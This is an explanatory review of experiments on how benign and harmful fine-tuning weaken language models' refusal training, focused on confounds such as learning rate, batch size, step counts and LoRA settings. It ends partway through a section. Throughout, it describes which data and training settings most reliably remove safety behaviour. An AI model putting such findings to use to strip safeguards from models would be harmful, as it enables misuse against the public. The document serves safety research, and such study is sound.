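# Experimental confounds in comparing how benign and harmful fine-tuning erode the safety of language models

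## What is being compared when benign and harmful fine-tuning are set side by side?

Fine-tuning means training an existing neural network further on a new, usually much smaller set of examples. Companies, researchers and hobbyists use it to adapt a general language model to a particular job, such as summarising medical notes or writing in a house style. Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for working malware, but the models often decline fewer of them after fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning, in which the training examples answer harmful requests, has this effect very reliably. Benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful content and is not intended to weaken safety, can have it too, usually to a lesser degree.

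Researchers disagree about whether benign and harmful fine-tuning data erode a model's safety in the same way. To find out, they train one copy of a model on each kind of data and compare the results. But the two runs have often differed in many ways besides the data, which confounds the comparison.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model does not consistently refuse harmful questions. It may answer one or produce more questions like it, since ordinary text contains both.

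Further training turns a base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and usually refuses harmful ones. Developers normally start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. For a harmful prompt, the good response is a refusal. Preference training usually follows, in which the model learns from judgments about which of two responses is better. Sometimes it learns directly from the pairs, and sometimes through a reward model, a second network that is trained to predict the judgments and grades the model's output. When the judgments come from people, the method that uses a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

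Many early experiments on fine-tuning and safety used Meta's Llama 2 chat models, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes how those models learned to refuse. The developers added adversarial prompts with safe replies to the supervised data, and they trained a reward model specifically for safety and used it in RLHF. They also put a safety instruction before prompts, collected the model's answers, and trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. These methods train refusal into the same weights the model uses for grammar and arithmetic, rather than into a separate module that checks requests, so later training on something unrelated can disturb it.

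Safety examples can make up a small part of this training. For Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 2.1 million supervised examples followed by 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety sets, supplied 10,957 of the supervised examples, about half of one percent. Even so, the training has a large effect on safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive stages of training on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, the instruct model after supervised fine-tuning to 3.0%, and the final instruct model after reinforcement learning to 3.9%. (The base model's other 61% were not necessarily refusals, because a rambling, unhelpful continuation also counts as safe.) The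 rate had already fallen by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training that can later remove refusal.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them, that determine its output. Supervised fine-tuning looks for a change to those numbers, Δθ, that makes the target responses more probable. For a system prompt s (a standing instruction at the head of the conversation), a user message u and a target response a, the loss is

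−log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ),

which gets smaller as the model gives the target a higher probability. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, works out which small change to the weights would lower their loss fastest, and moves the weights that way. The learning rate scales the size of the move. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

The fine-tuning loss has no term for safety. If the dataset consists of recipes and geography questions, any change in how the model handles malware requests is a by-product. With harmful data, the loss falls when the model answers requests that it used to refuse. Even then, the change would count as a loss of safety training only if it carried over to harmful requests outside the training set.

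Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. Where a layer has a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. The constant α scales the addition.

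The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the update can use. A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and B turns those into a change in the layer's output. With r = 1, every input shifts the output along the same line, by a larger or smaller amount. Full fine-tuning can alter all of the roughly 16.8 million entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA comes to resemble full fine-tuning as r rises, and that with Adam, a common optimiser, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. Two models fine-tuned at the same reported learning rate, one with LoRA and one without, may therefore have been trained quite differently.

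### The 2023 study behind the comparison

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on three kinds of data. Much of the later work starts from this study. The harmful data consisted of 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with answers. The identity-shifting data were ten examples that gave the model a new, obedient identity but contained no explicitly harmful content. The benign data were the public instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday questions and tasks, and, for Llama 2 only, LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. The researchers removed safety-related examples from Alpaca and Dolly before training.

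To measure the damage, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it fulfils the request completely), and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. The table below shows the main runs on Llama-2-7b-Chat, all of which used full fine-tuning. The step counts are calculated from the other columns.

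| Training data | Examples | Epochs | Learning rate | Batch size | Steps | Harmfulness rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful | 100 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 50 | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 5 | 0% → 72.1% |
| Benign: Alpaca | about 50,000 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | about 390 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Benign: Dolly | 14,624 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | about 115 | 0.6% → 12.1% |
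| Benign: LLaVA-Instruct | about 80,000 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | about 625 | 0% → 18.8% |

The ordering was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with harmfulness rates of 91.8% after 100 harmful examples, 87.3% after the identity-shifting data, 31.8% after Alpaca and 23.9% after Dolly. Later models also became more harmful after benign fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case.

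The runs in the table differ in their training settings as well as their data, so the last column can't safely be read as a ranking of the data. The harmful run used a learning rate two and a half times as high as the benign runs and a batch less than a tenth the size, while the Alpaca run took nearly eight times as many steps. These differences may not all affect the result in the same direction, and the table doesn't show their combined effect.

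OpenAI let customers set only the number of epochs when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues used five epochs for the harmful data, ten for the identity-shifting data and one for the benign datasets. They also reported shorter runs on the identity-shifting data. After three epochs, the harmfulness rate was 7.3%, compared with 31.8% for the benign Alpaca dataset, so a comparison at that point would have ranked the identity-shifting data as milder than Alpaca.

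Each dataset also had its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues kept the prompt the same before and after each fine-tuning run, which makes every before-and-after comparison fair. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores before any fine-tuning differed by prompt: 1.8% with the prompt for the harmful data, 0% with the identity-shifting one, 5.5% with Alpaca's and 4.5% with Dolly's.

Using different settings was a sensible way to estimate how much damage an attacker could do and how much an ordinary customer might do by accident, since the two would not choose the same settings. The researchers made this explicit in their supplementary runs with LoRA and similar methods, where they searched for the most effective settings for the harmful and identity-shifting data and used the officially recommended ones for Alpaca. The difference in settings becomes a problem only when somebody uses the resulting models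 to ask whether harmful and benign data work by different mechanisms.

### Three candidate mechanisms

In this debate, a mechanism is the internal change that causes the model to stop refusing. The three main candidates in the literature are lost recognition, lost refusal and learned harm.

Lost recognition means that the model no longer tells harmful requests from harmless ones, so nothing triggers a refusal. Here, a model recognizes harmful requests if its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt) differ between the two kinds of request in a way that later layers can use. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in six chat models. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, on each intact model's activations and applied it unchanged after harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples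 left the models refusing almost nothing, but the probe still tended to score harmful prompts above harmless ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one, was between 0.750 and 0.995, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This is weaker evidence against lost recognition than it appears. Three base models without safety training separated the same prompts almost as well, at 0.907 to 0.944, and a classifier that had only the words of each prompt reached 0.834 to 0.846. A network can evidently contain information about harm without using it to refuse. In 49 of 72 measurements after fine-tuning, the scores as a whole had also shifted so far that the probe's old cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" classified at most 60% of the prompts correctly. Whether a model in that state still "recognises" harm depends on what its later layers need, which a probe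 cannot determine.

A model has lost refusal when it still recognizes harmful requests but no longer refuses them. For this to differ from lost recognition, the model must represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give evidence that models do in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Shifting a model's activations along one direction led it to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting them along another produced refusals directly, without reversing its judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. *DataShield* (2026) applies the distinction to benign fine-tuning, hypothesizing that such training damages safety mainly by making the model more compliant in general. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmful data and the benign data that erode safety can both teach a model to comply instead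 of refusing, only on different inputs. If they are right, both kinds of data may erode safety through the same mechanism, rather than the two that others have described.

Learned harm means that training has pushed the model towards producing harmful content, beyond removing an obstacle to it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, show that this too can be separated from the others. They set to zero roughly one weight in every 100,000 to 200,000, choosing weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal, and could still identify harmful requests and explain the risks. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely brought the harmful answers back. This suggests that the ability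 to produce harmful content depends partly on its own set of weights, and that harmful data can act on that ability. The experiment does not show how much of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning happens this way.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "danger direction" as the change in a model's weights that training on harmful data produces. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a benign dataset, its weights moved steadily along that direction while its safety score collapsed. This does not establish that the model learned harm. Training on harmful answers teaches compliance as well as harmful content, so the movement could equally reflect a loss of refusal. The researchers also derived the danger direction from supervised fine-tuning, the same method they used on Dolly, but derived a contrasting "safety direction"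 from preference training. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the training method and have little to do with danger.

A single run can involve all three changes at once. Two datasets can also cause the same change to different degrees. Researchers most often overlook this possibility when they argue for distinct mechanisms, as *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) does for harmful and identity-shifting data. A slightly damaged model and a badly damaged one may appear to have different kinds of damage when probed.

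### How a confound misleads

A confound is a factor that differs between the two arms of a comparison along with the factor under study and could itself explain the result. It can make harmful and benign data seem to have different effects when their effects are the same. Suppose that after fine-tuning on either kind of data, a probe for harmful prompts is 95% accurate if the learning rate was low and 70% accurate if it was high. A researcher trains on the harmful data at the high rate and on the benign data at the low rate, finds 70% against 95%, and concludes that harmful data destroy recognition while benign data spare it, although the learning rate caused the entire difference.

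A confound can also hide a real difference. Suppose that after 50 steps, a model trained on harmful data complies with 60% of harmful requests, while a model trained on benign data complies with 10% and needs 1,000 steps to reach 60%. A researcher who stops the first run at 50 steps and the second at 1,000 will report 60% for both and see no difference. Training both models to the same level of compliance can be a good design for studying their internals, but it is a bad way to find out which data do more damage per step.

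The gap between 80.0% and 16.1% in the Llama 2 results is open to the same doubt. In separate tests on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally raised the harmfulness rate. Harmful data may well be much more damaging than benign data at equal settings, but we can't tell how much more from those two figures alone. Comparing results across papers is harder still, which Fraser and colleagues attribute to differing experimental conditions.

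A careful study uses the same safety metric and judge model (the model or classifier that labels responses as safe or unsafe) in both arms, so these are not confounds in the strict sense. They can still distort the comparison if they respond differently to the kinds of answer the two models give.

| Design choice | How it can distort the comparison | In the main Llama 2 runs of Qi and colleagues |
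|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, batch size and number of steps | One arm trains harder or longer than the other | Different for harmful and benign data |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning | The method limits which changes to the weights are possible | Full fine-tuning throughout |
| Other properties of the data | Quantity, format or system prompt differs along with harmfulness | Different in all of these |
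| Starting model and reference model | The arms begin from different checkpoints, or the baseline for measuring change is a poor one | Same chat model as start and baseline |
| Safety metric | An empty answer and a dangerous one may count the same | Share of responses with the top score |
| Judge model | Its errors may fall more heavily on one arm | GPT-4 throughout |

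## Can learning rate, batch size and number of steps create or hide a difference?

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the benign Alpaca dataset eight times, changing only the learning rate and batch size. The harmfulness rate after training ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%. Settings with this much influence can make two equally damaging kinds of data look different, or hide a real difference between them.

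### What the settings control

The learning rate scales each weight update, and the batch size determines how noisy the update is. Each example in a batch has its own gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise its loss fastest, and training moves the weights against the average of these gradients. Part of each gradient reflects what the dataset has in common, and the rest is specific to the example. The example-specific parts tend to cancel in a large batch, and the remaining noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 128 has about a third as much noise as a batch of 16.

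The number of steps follows from the other choices:

steps = examples × epochs ÷ batch size.

Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 while keeping the number of epochs fixed makes each step noisier and multiplies the number of steps by eight. Some training programs accumulate gradients, summing them over several batches before each weight update. Four accumulated batches of 16 act like one batch of 64, so a reported batch size can mislead readers who don't know the number of accumulated batches or processors.

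Harmful and benign datasets tend to get different training settings, even when nobody intends it, because harmful datasets are usually much smaller. The official recipe that Qi and colleagues followed for Alpaca and Dolly uses a batch size of 128, which exceeds the number of examples in their largest harmful dataset, so one epoch on that dataset would have been a single step. Small datasets therefore usually get small batches and several epochs, while large ones get large batches and one epoch.

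Giving both arms the same settings doesn't remove the confound because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, datasets of different sizes get different numbers of steps when the batch size and number of epochs are equal. At a batch size of 10 for five epochs, 100 harmful examples take 50 steps, while Dolly's 14,624 examples take about 7,300.

### Five steps against 390

The most lopsided comparison in the 2023 study is between its ten-example datasets and Alpaca. The model took five steps on ten examples and about 390 on Alpaca. Adding up the learning rate over all the steps gives a crude measure of how much training each run involved:

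- ten examples: 5 × 0.00005 = 0.00025
- Alpaca: 390 × 0.00002 = 0.0078

The total for the benign run is about 31 times as large. Yet the harmfulness rate reached 50.0% after ten harmful examples and 72.1% after ten identity-shifting ones, compared with 16.1% after Alpaca. If the total were a good measure of the amount of training, these settings would have biased the comparison towards finding more damage from the benign data, and the true difference between the datasets would be even larger than the measured one.

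How well the sum measures training depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Qi and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Leaving aside some small corrections, Adam changes each weight at each step by

−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of that weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays about the same from step to step, m and √v are nearly equal in size, and the weight moves by about η. The summed learning rate is therefore roughly the distance a weight would travel if every step pushed it the same way. Because Adam divides by the size of the gradients, making all of them ten times larger would barely change the result. Harmful examples can't move the weights further per step just because their loss is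 higher.

Most weights don't travel in a straight line, however. In the ten-example runs, every batch is the whole dataset, so sampling adds no noise and successive steps probably push in similar directions. In the Alpaca run, every batch is new. If the gradients for some weight were pure noise, its steps would form a random walk, and its typical distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of steps. That gives 0.00002 × √390, or about 0.0004, which is only 1.6 times the figure for the ten-example runs. The true ratio for most weights probably lies somewhere between 1.6 and 31. (Many training programs also lower the learning rate during a run, which makes the sum smaller than this calculation assumes.)

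The sum also doesn't measure the direction in which the weights change. A small change to the weights behind refusal could do more damage to safety than a large change to other weights.

### What changing the settings does to one benign dataset

The eight Alpaca runs all use the same data, so we can compare their settings. The step counts in the table are calculated from the dataset's size.

| Batch size | Steps | Harmfulness rate at learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Harmfulness rate at learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
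|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 3,125 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | about 1,560 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | about 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | about 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. Smaller batches usually raised it too, but by less, and we can't tell from the table whether the extra noise or the extra steps caused that increase.

The summed learning rate predicts these results poorly. It was 0.0625 for the run with a batch size of 16 and the lower learning rate, more than three times the 0.0195 for the run with a batch size of 128 and the higher learning rate, yet the first run was less harmful (23.6% against 34.2%). A few thousand small steps evidently did less damage than a few hundred larger ones, so a researcher could not make two arms comparable simply by equalising the sum.

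The table also shows that about half of the headline gap between 100 harmful examples and Alpaca disappears when the learning rate is the same and the batch size nearly the same. The original gap was 64 points (80.0% against 16.1%). The Alpaca run with the settings closest to the harmful run's used the same learning rate and a batch size of 16 instead of 10. It reached 46.4%, which cuts the gap to 34 points.

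The Alpaca run took more than sixty times as many steps, so the comparison doesn't show that the harmful data are only half as bad as they seemed. The problem is clearer with ten harmful examples, which produced a harmfulness rate of 50.0% in five steps, while Alpaca took about 3,125 steps to reach 46.4%. A researcher who looked only at the final rates might report that the two datasets do about the same damage.

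### Identity-shifting data also respond to the settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, searched for settings that would preserve safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, on Alpaca and on the ten identity-shifting examples from the 2023 study, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of accumulated batches and number of epochs. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulated batches made the models safer, though the text does not give the exact settings of the best models.

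The safety test used 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The attack success rate is the share of responses that a scoring rule marks as unsafe, and here the rule searched for typical refusal phrases. GPT-4o also scored the responses from 1 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful). MT-Bench, a set of general questions and tasks, measured the models' usefulness on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training data | Attack success rate, default → tuned | Average GPT-4o harmfulness score, default → tuned | MT-Bench score, default → tuned |
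|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% → 4.62% | 1.594 → 1.338 | 4.46 → 4.89 |
| Alpaca | 18.46% → 8.08% | 1.634 → 1.340 | 4.98 → 4.67 |
| Identity-shifting | 45.77% → 0% | 3.213 → 1.018 | 3.03 → 3.03 |

Kim and colleagues present this mainly as good news about benign fine-tuning, since it suggests that poor training choices cause much of the damage. The last row matters more for comparing mechanisms, because the identity-shifting data, which Qi and colleagues designed to make a model obey any instruction, were the most sensitive of the three to the settings. Since harmful data can also be sensitive to the settings, finding this sensitivity in a benign run is not evidence that benign data erode safety through a separate mechanism, as a side effect of rough training.

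Kim and colleagues did not run the same search on explicitly harmful data. The closest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The harmfulness rates were 50.0%, 80.3% and 80.0%, respectively. The number of steps rose with the number of examples, from 5 to 25 to 50, so either could explain the increase in harmfulness between the first two runs. The damage from harmful data may depend on the settings mainly in short or gentle runs, before it levels off.

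Kim and colleagues describe their default settings as the same as those of Qi and colleagues, but they used a batch size of 8 on each of two processors, or 16 in total, where Qi and colleagues used 128 for benign data. The smaller batch probably made their starting point unusually harmful. Qi and colleagues also tested their Alpaca model on AdvBench with a keyword search, and its attack success rate was 5.2%, lower than the 8.08% that Kim and colleagues reached after tuning. The keyword lists and system prompts may have differed, but much of the improvement on Alpaca seems to have come from undoing a small batch size that was not part of the official recipe.

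The range is even wider for the identity-shifting data. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 0% with the tuned settings of Kim and colleagues, 45.77% with their default settings, and 93.9% in the ten-epoch run of Qi and colleagues. All three runs fine-tuned the same chat model on the same ten examples. Differences in the test prompts may account for some of the spread, but a single figure for "the harm done by identity-shifting data" means very little without the settings.

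How much the tuning helped also depended on the model and the test. For models trained on Dolly, it lowered the attack success rate on AdvBench from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. On WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests to get around a model's safety training, the rate for Llama 2 fell only from 57.50% to 48.85%. Without a score for the original model on that test, it's hard to say how much of the 57.50% came from fine-tuning.

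### Do gentler settings just mean less learning?

The tuned models may be safer only because they learned less from Dolly. A model that has hardly changed will still refuse harmful requests, but it will also have learned hardly anything. If this explains the results, learning from Dolly could still unavoidably damage safety, and the search would only have found settings that limit learning, much as stopping early does.

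Kim and colleagues anticipated this and trained the slower-training models for more epochs. With a reduced learning rate, longer training lowered the attack success rate from 15.56% to 8.56%, while the MT-Bench score stayed the same or improved, at about 3.9. This is a reasonable reply, because more epochs should have raised the attack success rate if the low learning rate had only postponed the damage.

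One weakness of the reply is its keyword scoring, which counts a response as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "Hello!" and "illegal". A change in the model's writing style could therefore lower the attack success rate without making its answers safer. GPT-4o's scores agree with the keyword results in the main comparison, but only keyword scores are reported for the longer training.

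The other weakness is more serious, because MT-Bench does not measure whether a model learned its training data. Dolly consists of questions and answers written by Databricks employees, and a model that learned to imitate those answers perfectly might do worse on MT-Bench than the original chat model. Fine-tuning on Dolly does seem to lower the score. The official leaderboard gives Llama-2-7b-Chat 6.27 before any fine-tuning, and another group that tested it got 5.40, while no model in the table above reached 5. The judges differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But if fine-tuning on Dolly lowers the MT-Bench score, a model that learned less from Dolly should score higher, so the rise from 4.46 to 4.89 could mean that the model learned less.

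The tuned models also scored lower on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Llama 2 fell from 80.48 to 74.76, and the other two models fell as well. This may be because the tuned models stayed closer to the original models, including their tendency to refuse harmless requests that look suspicious, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

A direct test would measure how well each model predicts Dolly answers that it didn't see in training, or use a dataset whose answers a program can check. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue for the second approach, in which researchers choose the training settings by accuracy on the task. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on mathematics, science and reading questions. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, its accuracy rose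 from 48.07% to 74.07%, while the share of harmful responses to safety prompts fell from 5.11% to 3.62%. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 45.94% to 68.46% and harmful responses rose from 5.11% to 6.93%. Evidently, a model can learn a good deal from benign data with little measured loss of safety. This makes Kim and colleagues' argument more plausible, but it doesn't settle whether their tuned models had learned as much from Dolly as the default ones.

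Kim and colleagues explain their results with a "safety basin", a region around the original weights within which a model stays safe. They propose that large or noisy steps move the model out of this region. They found that models whose weights had changed more also had higher attack success rates. When they added random noise to a model's weights, the model lost its safety training at a noise level of 0.004, while its usefulness declined only slowly.

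So a model can lose its safety when its weights move far enough in a random direction, without any training data. But distance can't be the whole explanation. By the calculation above, the five-step runs moved each weight by no more than about 0.00025, a sixteenth of that noise level (assuming that Kim and colleagues measured the noise in the same units as the weights). Ten well-chosen examples can therefore remove safety with a much smaller move than random noise needs. Two datasets could push a model out of the same basin after very different distances, and a researcher who compared them at equal distances would be comparing different amounts of damage.

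### Datasets of equal size

Shrinking the benign dataset is one way to avoid comparing a small harmful dataset with a large benign one. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this as a control in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples or on 100 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly, normally for five epochs, and ran each experiment three times. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5. The average was 1.18 for the original model, 1.13 after the Alpaca examples, 1.21 after the Dolly examples and 3.55 after the harmful examples.

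This result is better evidence than the 2023 headline figures that harmful data do more damage, because the number of examples can't explain it. But the random benign examples did no measurable damage, so anyone studying mechanisms in these models would be comparing a damaged model with an intact one, and any internal difference might simply reflect that damage.

Other researchers have found severe damage from equally small benign datasets. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples chosen by how strongly their gradients conflict with those of safety training. In one condition, the attack success rate was 83.00% for the most conflicting examples and 54.20% for the least conflicting, and it stayed above 52% in every condition. The two studies used different scoring and different versions of the starting models, so they don't contradict each other directly.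 They do show that the effect of 100 benign examples can vary, so a researcher can't assume that a benign dataset of that size will leave a model safe, or that it won't.

Guan and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size when fine-tuning on benign Dolly examples that they had selected because they damage safety. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Across batch sizes of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, harmfulness peaked between 10 and 20. Qi and colleagues found that smaller batches generally do more damage, but these results show that the trend need not continue down to the smallest batches, even though those give the most steps per epoch.

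Harmfulness also peaked at around 50 to 100 examples, then fell as more were added. Guan and colleagues suggest that the larger sets contained more material unrelated to harmfulness. They added the most damaging examples first, so the make-up of the dataset changed along with its size, and the result is weak evidence of what happens when a researcher adds more of the same kind of data.

### Do more epochs make a model more or less harmful?

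Published results differ on whether training for more epochs makes a model more harmful. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca for one, three and five epochs, the harmfulness rate was 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 31.8% to 27.3% and then 23.0%. They suggested that overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of everything else, had also made the models worse at answering harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues contrast this with Lyu and colleagues (2024), who found that harmfulness generally rose with more epochs. In Fraser and colleagues' own experiments on Dolly and Alpaca, harmfulness rose or stayed level over five epochs.

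Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models five times with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, after four epochs on Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. The whole change in Qi and colleagues' Llama 2 results is smaller than that range, at under four points.

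The learning rate may matter too. Kim and colleagues argue that at a high rate, such as 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model loses its safety early and extra epochs make little difference, while at a lower rate it can recover with longer training. Their drop from 15.56% to 8.56% fits this account, as does Qi and colleagues' finding that the number of epochs made little difference when they trained on 100 harmful examples at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The account doesn't explain why Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery at a lower rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, though they also used LoRA, with which the same learning rate can have a different effect.

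The choice of safety metric explains some of the conflict more directly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness usually rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, except in Llama-3.2-1B. They measured it with Llama Guard, a classifier that labels responses as safe or unsafe. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs, but the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests generally rose. Two research groups running the same experiment could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of more epochs if they chose different metrics.

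A fall in harmfulness may also mean that the model has become less able to answer anything. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models trained for one, three and sometimes five epochs. Extra epochs seldom changed compliance with harmful requests in English much. In some other languages compliance fell, and the researchers suspect that the models had lost capability. *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) describes a similar pattern in models trained on PIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. More epochs raised accuracy and left harmfulness about the same with two wordings of the training prompts, but lowered both with two others.

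The number of epochs can affect each dataset differently, which can change how the datasets compare. The clearest example is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Qi and colleagues tested after three and five epochs of fine-tuning on both Alpaca and the identity-shifting data. After three epochs, the harmfulness rate was 27.3% for Alpaca and 7.3% for the identity-shifting data. After five, the rates were 23.0% and 49.1%, respectively. The ranking reversed even though each comparison used the same number of epochs for both datasets.

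## Do LoRA and full fine-tuning give different answers?

Benign fine-tuning usually damages safety less with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to frozen weights, than with full fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised a model's attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, while the rate was 2.4% after LoRA training on 100 such examples. But the two methods need different learning rates, and much of the gap may come from how aggressively each model was trained. With harmful data, the gap nearly disappears when researchers search for the most damaging settings for each method.

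### Why equal settings don't mean equal training

Full fine-tuning normally changes the weights in far more independent directions than the rank of a typical LoRA run allows. Biderman and colleagues (2024), cited in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), found that capturing 90% of the variance in a full update to Llama-2-7B took 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank. On code and mathematics, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning. The limit on rank may matter less for refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. An update may therefore need only a few directions to stop the model refusing.

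The scaling factor can also confuse comparisons. LoRA usually multiplies its weight update by α/r, so an α of 16 gives a factor of 2 at rank 8 but 0.25 at rank 64. Some researchers divide α by √r instead, because the usual factor shrinks the gradients as the rank grows. Alderete and colleagues do this with r = 16 and α = 64, which gives a factor of 16 instead of 4. Two papers can therefore report the same rank and α but scale their updates differently.

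Researchers using LoRA also choose which weight matrices to adapt. Dettmers and colleagues (2023) found that LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model when they adapted only two of the attention matrices, but matched it when they adapted every linear layer. This choice could matter for safety too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* traces the loss of refusal after benign fine-tuning mainly to the last layers, especially their feed-forward blocks. A LoRA run that adapts only attention can't change the weights in those blocks.

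The best learning rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, according to Biderman and colleagues. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), which is about adding safety training to a model, uses the same ratio, with 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. It reports that full fine-tuning at too high a rate tends to make a model forget what it knew, while LoRA at too low a rate often learns slowly.

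A rough calculation shows where a factor of ten could come from. B starts at zero and A starts as small random numbers, with a typical size of about 0.009 in a common implementation when the layer has 4,096 inputs. At the first step, Adam moves each entry of B by about the learning rate, η. Each entry of the full weight matrix then changes by the sum of r small terms with random signs, multiplied by the scaling factor:

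(α/r) × √r × 0.009 × η.

For r = 32 and α = 64, this comes to about 0.1η. Full fine-tuning at the same learning rate would move the entry by about η, ten times as far. LoRA speeds up later, as A and B grow together, so a shared learning rate slows LoRA most in short runs, and experiments with only 10 or 100 examples are usually short.

### When each dataset gets its own method

Suppose a researcher uses full fine-tuning for a small harmful dataset and LoRA for a large benign one, perhaps because LoRA needs less memory. Write H for the attack success rate after harmful data and B for the rate after benign data. The measured gap has two parts:

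H(full) − B(LoRA) = [H(full) − B(full)] + [B(full) − B(LoRA)].

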